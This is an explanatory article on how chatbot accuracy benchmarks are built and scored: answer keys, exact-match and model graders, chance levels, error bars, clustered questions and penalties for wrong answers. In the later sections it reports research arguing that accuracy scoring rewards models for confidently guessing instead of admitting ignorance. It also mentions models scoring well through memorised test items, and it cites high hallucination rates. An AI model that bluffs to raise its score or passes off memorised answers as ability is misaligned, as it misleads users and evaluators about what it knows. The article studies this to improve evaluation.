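# How to measure whether a chatbot is accurate: benchmarks, exam questions and careless grading

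## The parts of an accuracy score

An accuracy score is the share of a set of questions that a chatbot answered correctly, as judged by a grader. Developers publish these scores when they release new models, and customers, journalists and governments use them to compare models. The questions and the method of marking the answers together make up a benchmark. Its answer key lists what counts as correct for each question, and each entry is called a reference answer. The grader is the person, program or language model that marks each reply. A language model is the software inside a chatbot, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The questions, the answer key and the grader all affect the score, so errors in the key or careless grading can change it even when the chatbot stays the same.

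Seven benchmarks come up repeatedly in arguments about how far to trust such scores:

- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues' *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with 12,032 questions and up to ten options for each, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built partly out of MMLU.
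- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, experts wrote them so that a web search would not give the answer away. Testers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest need a short answer.
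- FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, has 338 original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical one takes a specialist several hours.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cleaned it up and cut it to 1,000 questions as *SimpleQA Verified*.
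- AA-Omniscience, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics. Its main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance.

### From question to score

One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year on which the RIAA, the trade body of the American record industry, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018. The wording is this specific because Wei and colleagues had their question writers ask for a date or a year and never simply "when", which has several true answers. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two agreed. Some wrong entries still get through checks like these.

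A tester now sends the question to the chatbot, usually with instructions. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues ask for only the answer and tell the chatbot that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues ask for reasoning and then a final answer. Testers often leave such details out of their reports. Epoch AI says this is one reason it is hard to work out why two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark differ.

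The reply may be a bare date or three paragraphs, and a person or a program has to find the answer in it. The original MMLU didn't need this step, because Hendrycks and colleagues looked up the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most likely letter as its answer. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues let the model reason in writing and then run a program that searches the reply for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. If that fails, the program tries a looser pattern, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random. The *Scoring Policy* of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that publishes free software for testing models, instead counts a reply that ignores the requested format as incorrect and keeps it in the total. A chatbot that reasons well but gives its answer in an unrecognised format therefore has roughly one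 chance in ten of a point under Wang's rule and none under UK AISI's.

Marking scripts can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script from the data-science site Kaggle that takes the last number after a fixed phrase and treats a full stop as the decimal point, although French and German writers use a comma. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) makes such failures visible by separately counting wrong answers, replies with no readable answer and crashed runs, though none of the three earns a point.

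The grader then compares the chatbot's answer with the reference answer. Suppose the *Cry Pretty* question gets four replies: one right, one right but worded differently, one vague, and one wrong but fluent. Here is how each is graded by a program that accepts only the exact text of the reference answer, and under the written rules of SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

| Reply | Exact text | SimpleQA's rules | AA-Omniscience's rules |
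|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2018 | correct | correct | correct |
| The RIAA certified it on 23 October 2018. | incorrect | correct | correct |
| In October 2018. | incorrect | not attempted | partially correct |
| *Cry Pretty* came out in September 2018 and sold so well that the RIAA certified it Gold within weeks, on October 5. | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

"23 October 2018" and "October 23, 2018" are the same day but different text, and the program compares only text. "In October 2018" is harder to grade because it is true but does not answer the question. Under SimpleQA's rules, a reply that leaves out part of the reference answer without contradicting it gets the same mark as an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Jackson and colleagues have a separate mark for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail. A hurried grader might well mark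 "In October 2018" correct. The fluent reply contradicts the key, so it is marked wrong under every grading method. Without the key, it would be the hardest of the four to catch, because it is specific, well written and mostly true.

The grading rules also differ on hedged answers. SimpleQA marks a response incorrect if it offers two candidate answers, even if one is right. AA-Omniscience counts a response as not attempted if the model first admits it does not know and then names two candidates.

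Last comes the average. In the usual scheme a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none:

accuracy = correct ÷ (correct + partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

If a chatbot's replies to a benchmark fall equally into the table's four types, its accuracy is 25% under exact text matching, 50% under SimpleQA's rules, and 75% under a grader that accepts vague replies. A broad benchmark's score also averages across subjects, which hides differences between them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that practitioners widely read MMLU's single figure as a measure of general capability, although its questions may draw on separate abilities.

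### The form of the answer

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, because a program only has to compare one letter with another. The hard part is writing options that are plausible but actually wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that picking the right answer from a list is a different skill from producing one, and people mostly use chatbots to produce answers. Some questions do not fit the format at all, such as the proof problems and open-ended questions that the reviewers of MMLU-Pro removed.

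Short-answer questions don't give the model a list of options. They work when the question has only one correct answer and that answer is a name, date, number or formula. FrontierMath extends this format to the limit of what a computer can check. The model submits a short Python program that returns a number or a mathematical expression, and a correct result scores 1. But the score depends only on the result, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that a model can reach a correct result through wrong reasoning.

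A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some false, and no single reference answer covers them all. Graders of long answers often use a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each point. A rubric makes grading more consistent, but it covers only what its writer thought to list. Wei and colleagues chose short questions to avoid these difficulties, and they left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests this by asking for the same fact once on its own and once inside a longer request.

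Full proofs take the most work to grade. The question often states the conclusion ("prove that..."), so the grader has to check every step instead of just comparing final lines. *Hard2Verify* (2025) follows mathematics competitions in giving full points only to an entirely correct solution.

### Graders

The simplest grader is exact match. In UK AISI's version, a program tidies the text of the reply and the reference answer, then checks whether they are identical. This takes very little computation, but it rejects many good answers because chatbots often reply in full sentences. A looser rule, which Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) call "contains" in *Judging the Judges*, accepts any reply that includes the reference answer. If the reference answer is "October 23, 2018", this rule accepts a full sentence giving that date, but it also accepts the wrong reply "It was not October 23,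 2018, but a week later."

Any grader can make two kinds of mistakes: false rejects, which are right answers marked wrong, and false accepts, which are wrong answers marked right. Strict graders make many false rejects, and lenient graders make many false accepts. Loosening a rule to reduce false rejects tends to increase false accepts.

Programs can do more than compare text when clear rules determine whether two answers are equal, as they do for numbers but not for most ordinary prose. For example, the number matcher in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* removes currency signs and thousands separators before it compares values, and mathematical software can establish that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same.

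To mark prose answers, testers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that much of the literature calls an "LLM judge". It can recognise a paraphrase, and it requires one extra model request for each reply. Even the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that Phan and colleagues label "exact-match" go to a model grader, which allows for equivalent forms such as decimals and fractions. The grader's verdict is also text, so the software has to extract it, as it would an answer. In UK AISI's software, the grader has to write "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", and a text pattern then picks out the letter.

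How reliably a model grades answers depends heavily on whether it is given the reference answer. If it is, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing; otherwise it has to know the answer itself or go by how the reply sounds. Chandak and colleagues expect comparison to be easier generally, but they give an exception. If the question asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop, checking the reply for a loop is simpler than working out whether it is the reference graph drawn differently.

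The written instructions given to model graders can also be careless. Wei and colleagues' instructions for SimpleQA require a number to be right to the last significant figure, so if the key has 120k, 124k passes and 113k fails. But they later count 1.75 as a correct answer for a man's height when the key has 1.73 m, because the question already mentioned metres. The example was presumably meant to show that units can be left out, but as written it would lead the grader to accept a wrong answer. The same example appears in the instructions for AA-Omniscience, which are also inconsistent about precision. They count 100.2 million as correct when the key has 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the key has 28.

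People can mark every format, including proofs, if they have the expertise and the time. Thakur and colleagues call human marking the gold standard, but also expensive, slow and often impractical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few that people grade carefully. This is sensible for reducing the effect of luck, which averages out over many questions, but adding questions doesn't correct a grader's consistent bias.

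### Four rival explanations for a high score

A chatbot can score high because it is able to answer the kind of question being tested, but guessing, shortcuts, memorized answers and lenient grading can also raise its score. All four can happen without anyone cheating, and evidence that a chatbot is accurate has to rule them out.

Guessing is the easiest part of an accuracy score to quantify. The chance level, or the score expected from random picks, is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. It is much lower for questions that require a short answer, though not zero if the answer is likely to be a small whole number. FrontierMath therefore has a "guessproofness" requirement for its problems. When a model reached a right answer by faulty reasoning, Humanity's Last Exam encouraged the question's writer to change details such as the number of options.

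A shortcut is a way to pick the right option without answering the question. Three options may resemble one another while the fourth stands out, or the wrong options may share a style because one author or one model wrote them all. A model that uses such patterns can score well above chance with no knowledge of the subject.

A model can score well because it remembers the test, through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had students gather MMLU's questions from free websites, and developers train their models on text from the web. A test of factual recall is meant to check whether a model remembers facts, but the score is misleading if the model has memorised the test item itself and could not answer a differently worded question about the same thing. Benchmark makers respond by withholding questions. Phan and colleagues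 keep a private set, Jackson and colleagues have released only a tenth of theirs, and Epoch AI has made 12 of its 338 problems public. Developers may still have access to withheld questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, under what *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes as a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

Lenient grading can inflate a model's score as long as its replies are plausible. This can happen even on fresh, private questions with no answer options, where guessing, shortcuts and memory help little. The fluent reply about October 5, for example, gets a point whenever the grader has no answer key or reads too fast.

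## What score guessing can reach, and how certain a score is

If each question has m options, a random guess is right with probability 1/m, which is the chance level. This holds even if some letters are correct more often than others. If C is the correct answer to 40% of a test's four-option questions, a random guesser still has a one in four chance on every question. A chatbot that always answers C would score 40%, but it would not be guessing at random. If the number of options varies, as in MMLU-Pro, the chance level is the average of 1/m over the questions.

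Any particular guesser will land somewhat above or below that level. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that researchers treat chance as a single number although it has a spread. The number of right guesses follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With n questions and p = 1/m:

average number right = n × p

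standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions. A guesser gets 49.5 right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6.1 questions, or 3.1 percentage points. By the binomial distribution, a guesser gets 60 or more right 5.3% of the time and 61 or more 3.8% of the time. So 61 right, or 30.8%, is the lowest score that a guesser reaches less than one time in twenty.

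The score a chatbot needs to show it isn't just guessing depends heavily on the length of the test. With four options per question, it is 9 right (45%) on a 20-question test and about 25.6% on MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions. A score of 30% on MMLU is overwhelming evidence against pure guessing, but a guesser would score at least 30% on a 20-question test more than a third of the time.

### The correction for guessing

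Test designers have long tried to subtract the luck. Suppose a chatbot knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

On a four-option test, this correction turns 25% into 0% and 40% into 20%. On a ten-option test, it turns 40% into 33%, because guessing accounts for less of the score. If the chatbot answers every question on a four-option test, the correction gives the same result as subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer, since a blind guesser gets about one question right for every three wrong.

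The correction for guessing is weak because it assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (1988), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the corrected scores do not approximate what people would have scored without guessing. The testing organisation ETS had listed many of the reasons by 1952 in its *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*: people have partial knowledge, rule out some options, favour certain positions in the list and differ in their willingness to gamble.

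Suppose a chatbot can rule out two of the four options on every question and picks at random between the other two. It scores 50%, which the correction turns into 33%, even though it doesn't know the answer to any question. A chatbot that is misled by well-written wrong options can score below chance, which makes its corrected score negative. The formula is still useful for putting four-option and ten-option tests on a similar scale. It doesn't change the ranking of models that answered every question on the same test. On a four-option test, it increases both the gaps between scores and their uncertainty by a third.

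### The best of many attempts

The 30.8% bar applies to a chatbot that took the test once. Researchers often try many prompts (versions of the instructions and worked examples they give the model) and report the best result. If ten people guess every answer on a test, the highest score will almost always be above 1/m.

Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the best of t attempts with the best of t random guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer questions right. All t guessers get k or fewer right with probability F(k)^t, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. Averaging over every possible k gives the expected maximum:

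expected best score = (1/n) × the sum over k of k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

The best of 10 guessers averages 57.5% on 100 two-option questions. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average that high. The luckiest guesser often beats this average, so a threshold that guessing would reach only one time in twenty has to be higher. On 198 four-option questions, the best of 10 guessers averages about 30%, and the one-in-twenty threshold rises from 61 correct answers for a single guesser to 67, or 33.8%, for the best of 10.

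Yauney and Mimno ran six small open models on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. They generally tried 200 sets of worked examples and kept the best score. In 255 of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, the best score beat ordinary chance, but 56 of those 255 failed the stricter test. Five tasks produced 51 of the failures. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and were weak even then, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current chatbots. The method applies to any test hard enough that models score near chance. In two other research groups' published results, between 3% and 10% of the scores above ordinary chance fell short of the expected maximum.

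The calculation may set the bar too high, because one model's answers to 200 similar prompts resemble each other more than the answers of 200 independent guessers do. It also needs t, the number of prompts tried, which researchers seldom publish. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 language-processing conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number tried.

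### Error bars

For a chatbot well above chance, it is more useful to ask how far the score would have moved on a different set of similar questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic sets out the standard approach: Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a large imaginary pool, and the score as an estimate of accuracy on the whole pool. The typical size of the estimate's error is the standard error. For right-or-wrong marking and a score s:

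standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

A score of 80% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 74.4% to 85.6%. If a tester repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to check developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 1.6-point gap is smaller than the standard error, so it is no reason to doubt either figure. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI's score was 2.7 points higher than Mistral's, a difference of exactly one standard error.

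NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the imaginary pool of all similar questions. The usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST analysed 22 models and found that two models may differ significantly on the GPQA Diamond questions without differing significantly on questions of that kind. Most people who quote a benchmark score mean generalized accuracy, so they need the wider interval.

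Even on fixed questions a score varies, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces only the prediction part of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). In Miller's worked example, where difficulty runs evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

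Miller advises against the alternative of lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In a true-or-false version of the example, a temperature of zero removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise, so the total is unchanged and averaging can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, where the total noise was similar at low and high temperatures and only the split between prediction noise and data noise changed.

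The standard formula fails on very small tests. If a chatbot gets 20 out of 20, then s × (1 − s) is zero and so is the error bar, as if 20 questions could prove that the chatbot never makes mistakes. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that still works near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The 2.5-point shortfall in coverage is small, and the stronger reason to switch is that the standard formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, because the best models now often score near 100%.

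### Related questions

All these formulas count each question as a separate piece of evidence. But many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage or one question translated into several languages, and a model that misreads the passage may get the whole cluster wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for how far the marks within each cluster rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44, three times as large. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger than the unclustered error, so the size of the correction has to be calculated from the data.

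Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered the problems. Qiu then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems for each of four designs, and checked how much the scores varied and how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set.

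| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the full-collection score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals were about equally wide in all four rows because the ordinary formula uses only the score and the number of problems. An old result from survey research explains most of the growth in the standard error. With V questions per cluster and a correlation ρ between questions in the same cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1) × ρ). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for these templates, so ten versions of each of ten templates give a factor of 2.8 and carry about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. The measured factor was larger, about 3.5, mainly because the 100-template draws used much of the limited supply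 of templates and so varied unusually little.

Clustered standard errors are hard to estimate from only a few clusters. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose, raised the bottom row to only 85%. Qiu got closer to 95% by taking ρ from a separate pilot. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The project a task came from accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results.

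### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 160 of 198 questions right and model B gets 150, a gap of 5.1 points. If the tester knows only the totals, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, or 4.1 points. The gap is 1.2 standard errors, well below the usual threshold of 1.96.

If both models answered the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose A alone is right on 15 questions and B alone on 5. The paired standard error is 2.2 points, and the gap is significant. If A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20, with the same total scores as before, the standard error is 3.6 points and the gap could easily be luck. The more the models tend to miss the same questions, the more pairing helps, and it requires no extra testing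 if the tester has kept the individual marks.

Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Pairing therefore works best together with repeated answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

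Before running a test, the same quantities tell a tester how many questions to write. To detect a true gap δ four times out of five, while raising a false alarm one time in twenty when the models are equal:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ δ²

Here v is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' marks. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions if the two models' question-by-question results have a correlation of 0.5. But under the example's own assumptions v is 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the figure to 727. Both figures also leave out prediction noise, because they assume the tester knows each model's exact probability of answering correctly. With one ordinary answer per question, v rises to 5/12 and the test needs about 3,600 questions. With ten answers per question, it needs about 1,000. On a test of 198 questions, the smallest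 gap a tester can expect to detect four times out of five is about 13 points with single answers and 7 with ten. Many claimed improvements on tests of this size are smaller than that.

Ranking many models raises the same problem as picking the best of many attempts, because it involves many comparisons at once. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined published MMLU scores for nine older models, which make 36 pairs. At the usual significance threshold, 36 comparisons between equally good models would produce about two false alarms on average. After a correction for this, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. These gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, would each have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the total scores, though, and a paired comparison using the models' results on each question might still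 show some of these gaps to be significant.

### Noise that more questions do not remove

A larger test shrinks the standard error but not a model grader's consistent bias, and another grader might have given a different score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much of the variance comes from the questions, the prompt wording and the grader. On 141 replies from a safety benchmark, differences in overall strictness between three model graders accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17%. In this case and another on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a normal report would have shown.

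Messing also had model graders judge 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The aim was to estimate the average verdict over three graders and five prompts. With one grader, one prompt and 2,000 contests, intervals meant to contain that average 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. They did worse with more contests, because they narrowed around the one grader's opinion instead of the average.

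The ordinary standard error works much better for multiple-choice tests with an answer key. On MMLU, Messing traced about 80% of the variance to the questions and under 3% to prompt wording, so the standard error captures most of it. Those figures exclude a prompt that didn't ask the model to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off replies. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

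Some published error bars leave out data noise, the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks. Wang calls this incorrect because it ignores data noise. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard and found that the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. No pair remained separate after Messing included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to them.

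Better error bars still only show how much a score would vary, and a score can vary very little and still be wrong. A chatbot that has memorised the answers to 60 of 198 four-option questions and guesses the rest will average 48%, more than seven standard deviations above chance, without any ability in the subject. Shortcuts in the answer options can also raise a score without that ability. On a short-answer test, a chatbot that is right 30% of the time will score 65% if the grader accepts half of its wrong answers. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval extends less than one point either side of 65%, although the true accuracy is 35 points lower.

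## How much a wrong answer should cost

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same mark, zero. Suppose a chatbot's best answer has a probability p of being right. On average, giving that answer earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is therefore the better policy whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which is right about one time in 365.

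### The case that marking teaches bluffing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why chatbots so confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In one example, the team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

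Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this, because developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I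 don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so o4-mini had led only because it guessed more often.

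This is good evidence that accuracy scores reward bluffing, but weaker evidence that they cause it, because the experiments varied the prompts and the scoring but not the training. A direct test would train two copies of a model under different marking rules and compare how often they bluff.

Another objection is that better models with web search might get nearly everything right, which would make the problem disappear. Kalai and colleagues reply that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and that scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

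### Setting the price

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering with confidence p earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A tester who wants chatbots to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t can solve for the penalty:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

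With that penalty, the average gain from answering is (p − t) ÷ (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 3 points for a threshold of 0.75.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

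A chatbot that is 60% sure should answer under the middle rule and abstain under the strictest one. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

A tester can give t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer, instead of deducting points for wrong answers. The two schemes rank chatbots identically because one is a rescaling of the other. Kalai and colleagues used the second in their main experiment because they found it easier to explain. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it is better to answer only when more than 75% sure.

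The right value of t depends on the harm a wrong answer does, not on the mathematics. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the capacity of a lift.

### Penalties in human exams

Exam boards used such penalties long before chatbots existed. Kalai and colleagues list tests that have penalised errors or rewarded blank answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE.

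The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on a five-option question. That puts t at 20%, the chance level. Like the correction for guessing, the deduction made a blind guess worth zero on average, but a student who could rule out even one option still did better by guessing. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the penalty in 2016, saying that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

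Penalties for wrong answers also make a score depend partly on temperament, because a timid student can score lower than a bold one who knows no more. Exam boards have good reason to keep that difference out of their scores, but people choosing a chatbot should want a score that reflects how readily it guesses, because they bear the consequences of its bad guesses.

### How SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience count abstentions

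From SimpleQA's counts of correct, incorrect and not attempted replies, Wei and colleagues work out the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They then combine the two shares into an F-score, a kind of average called the harmonic mean:

F = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

The F-score penalises bad guesses only mildly. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a chatbot with an F-score of 60% gains by guessing at anything it is more than 30% sure of. The threshold is lower for weaker chatbots and never exceeds 50%. Wei and colleagues also suggested a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. Many people ignore both and quote SimpleQA's plain accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues note its makers did not intend.

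SimpleQA Verified keeps SimpleQA's three categories and F-score. Haas and colleagues built it partly because the original had wrong reference answers, and they also improved the instructions for the model grader. Wrong reference answers do more damage when errors carry a penalty. A correct reply marked against a wrong key scores 0 instead of 1 if there is no penalty, but −3 if the penalty is 3, which is worse than the score for abstaining.

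For AA-Omniscience, which also has the mark "partially correct", Jackson and colleagues calculate two figures besides accuracy:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The index uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a program that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, has a higher index, about −6.

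A hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the questions a chatbot failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of the chatbot's answers are false. A chatbot with 80 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 abstentions has a rate of 50%, although only one in nine of its answers is wrong. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 53%, because the denominator falls from 20 questions to 19.

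A low rate also isn't evidence of knowledge. In a snapshot from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

### The rates in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised AA-Omniscience, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public and correcting faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

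On this version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but its accuracy is second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning effort and the Google models at "high".

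These differences bear on whether marking causes bluffing. All three companies face the same popular benchmarks, so their marking rules alone cannot explain a range from 4% to 59%. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over the rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought it down from 92% to 51% in September, with a modest gain in accuracy. The success of a benchmark that penalises errors may have encouraged such changes, which would fit Kalai's argument, but the scores don't show why a company made them.

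Artificial Analysis gives enough figures to compare three models, and which one is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, while Argon answered 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5's index of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% correctly and about 17% incorrectly. The table below shows their scores per 100 questions under four penalties. The column for a penalty of 1 is the published index, and the other columns are calculated from rounded figures.

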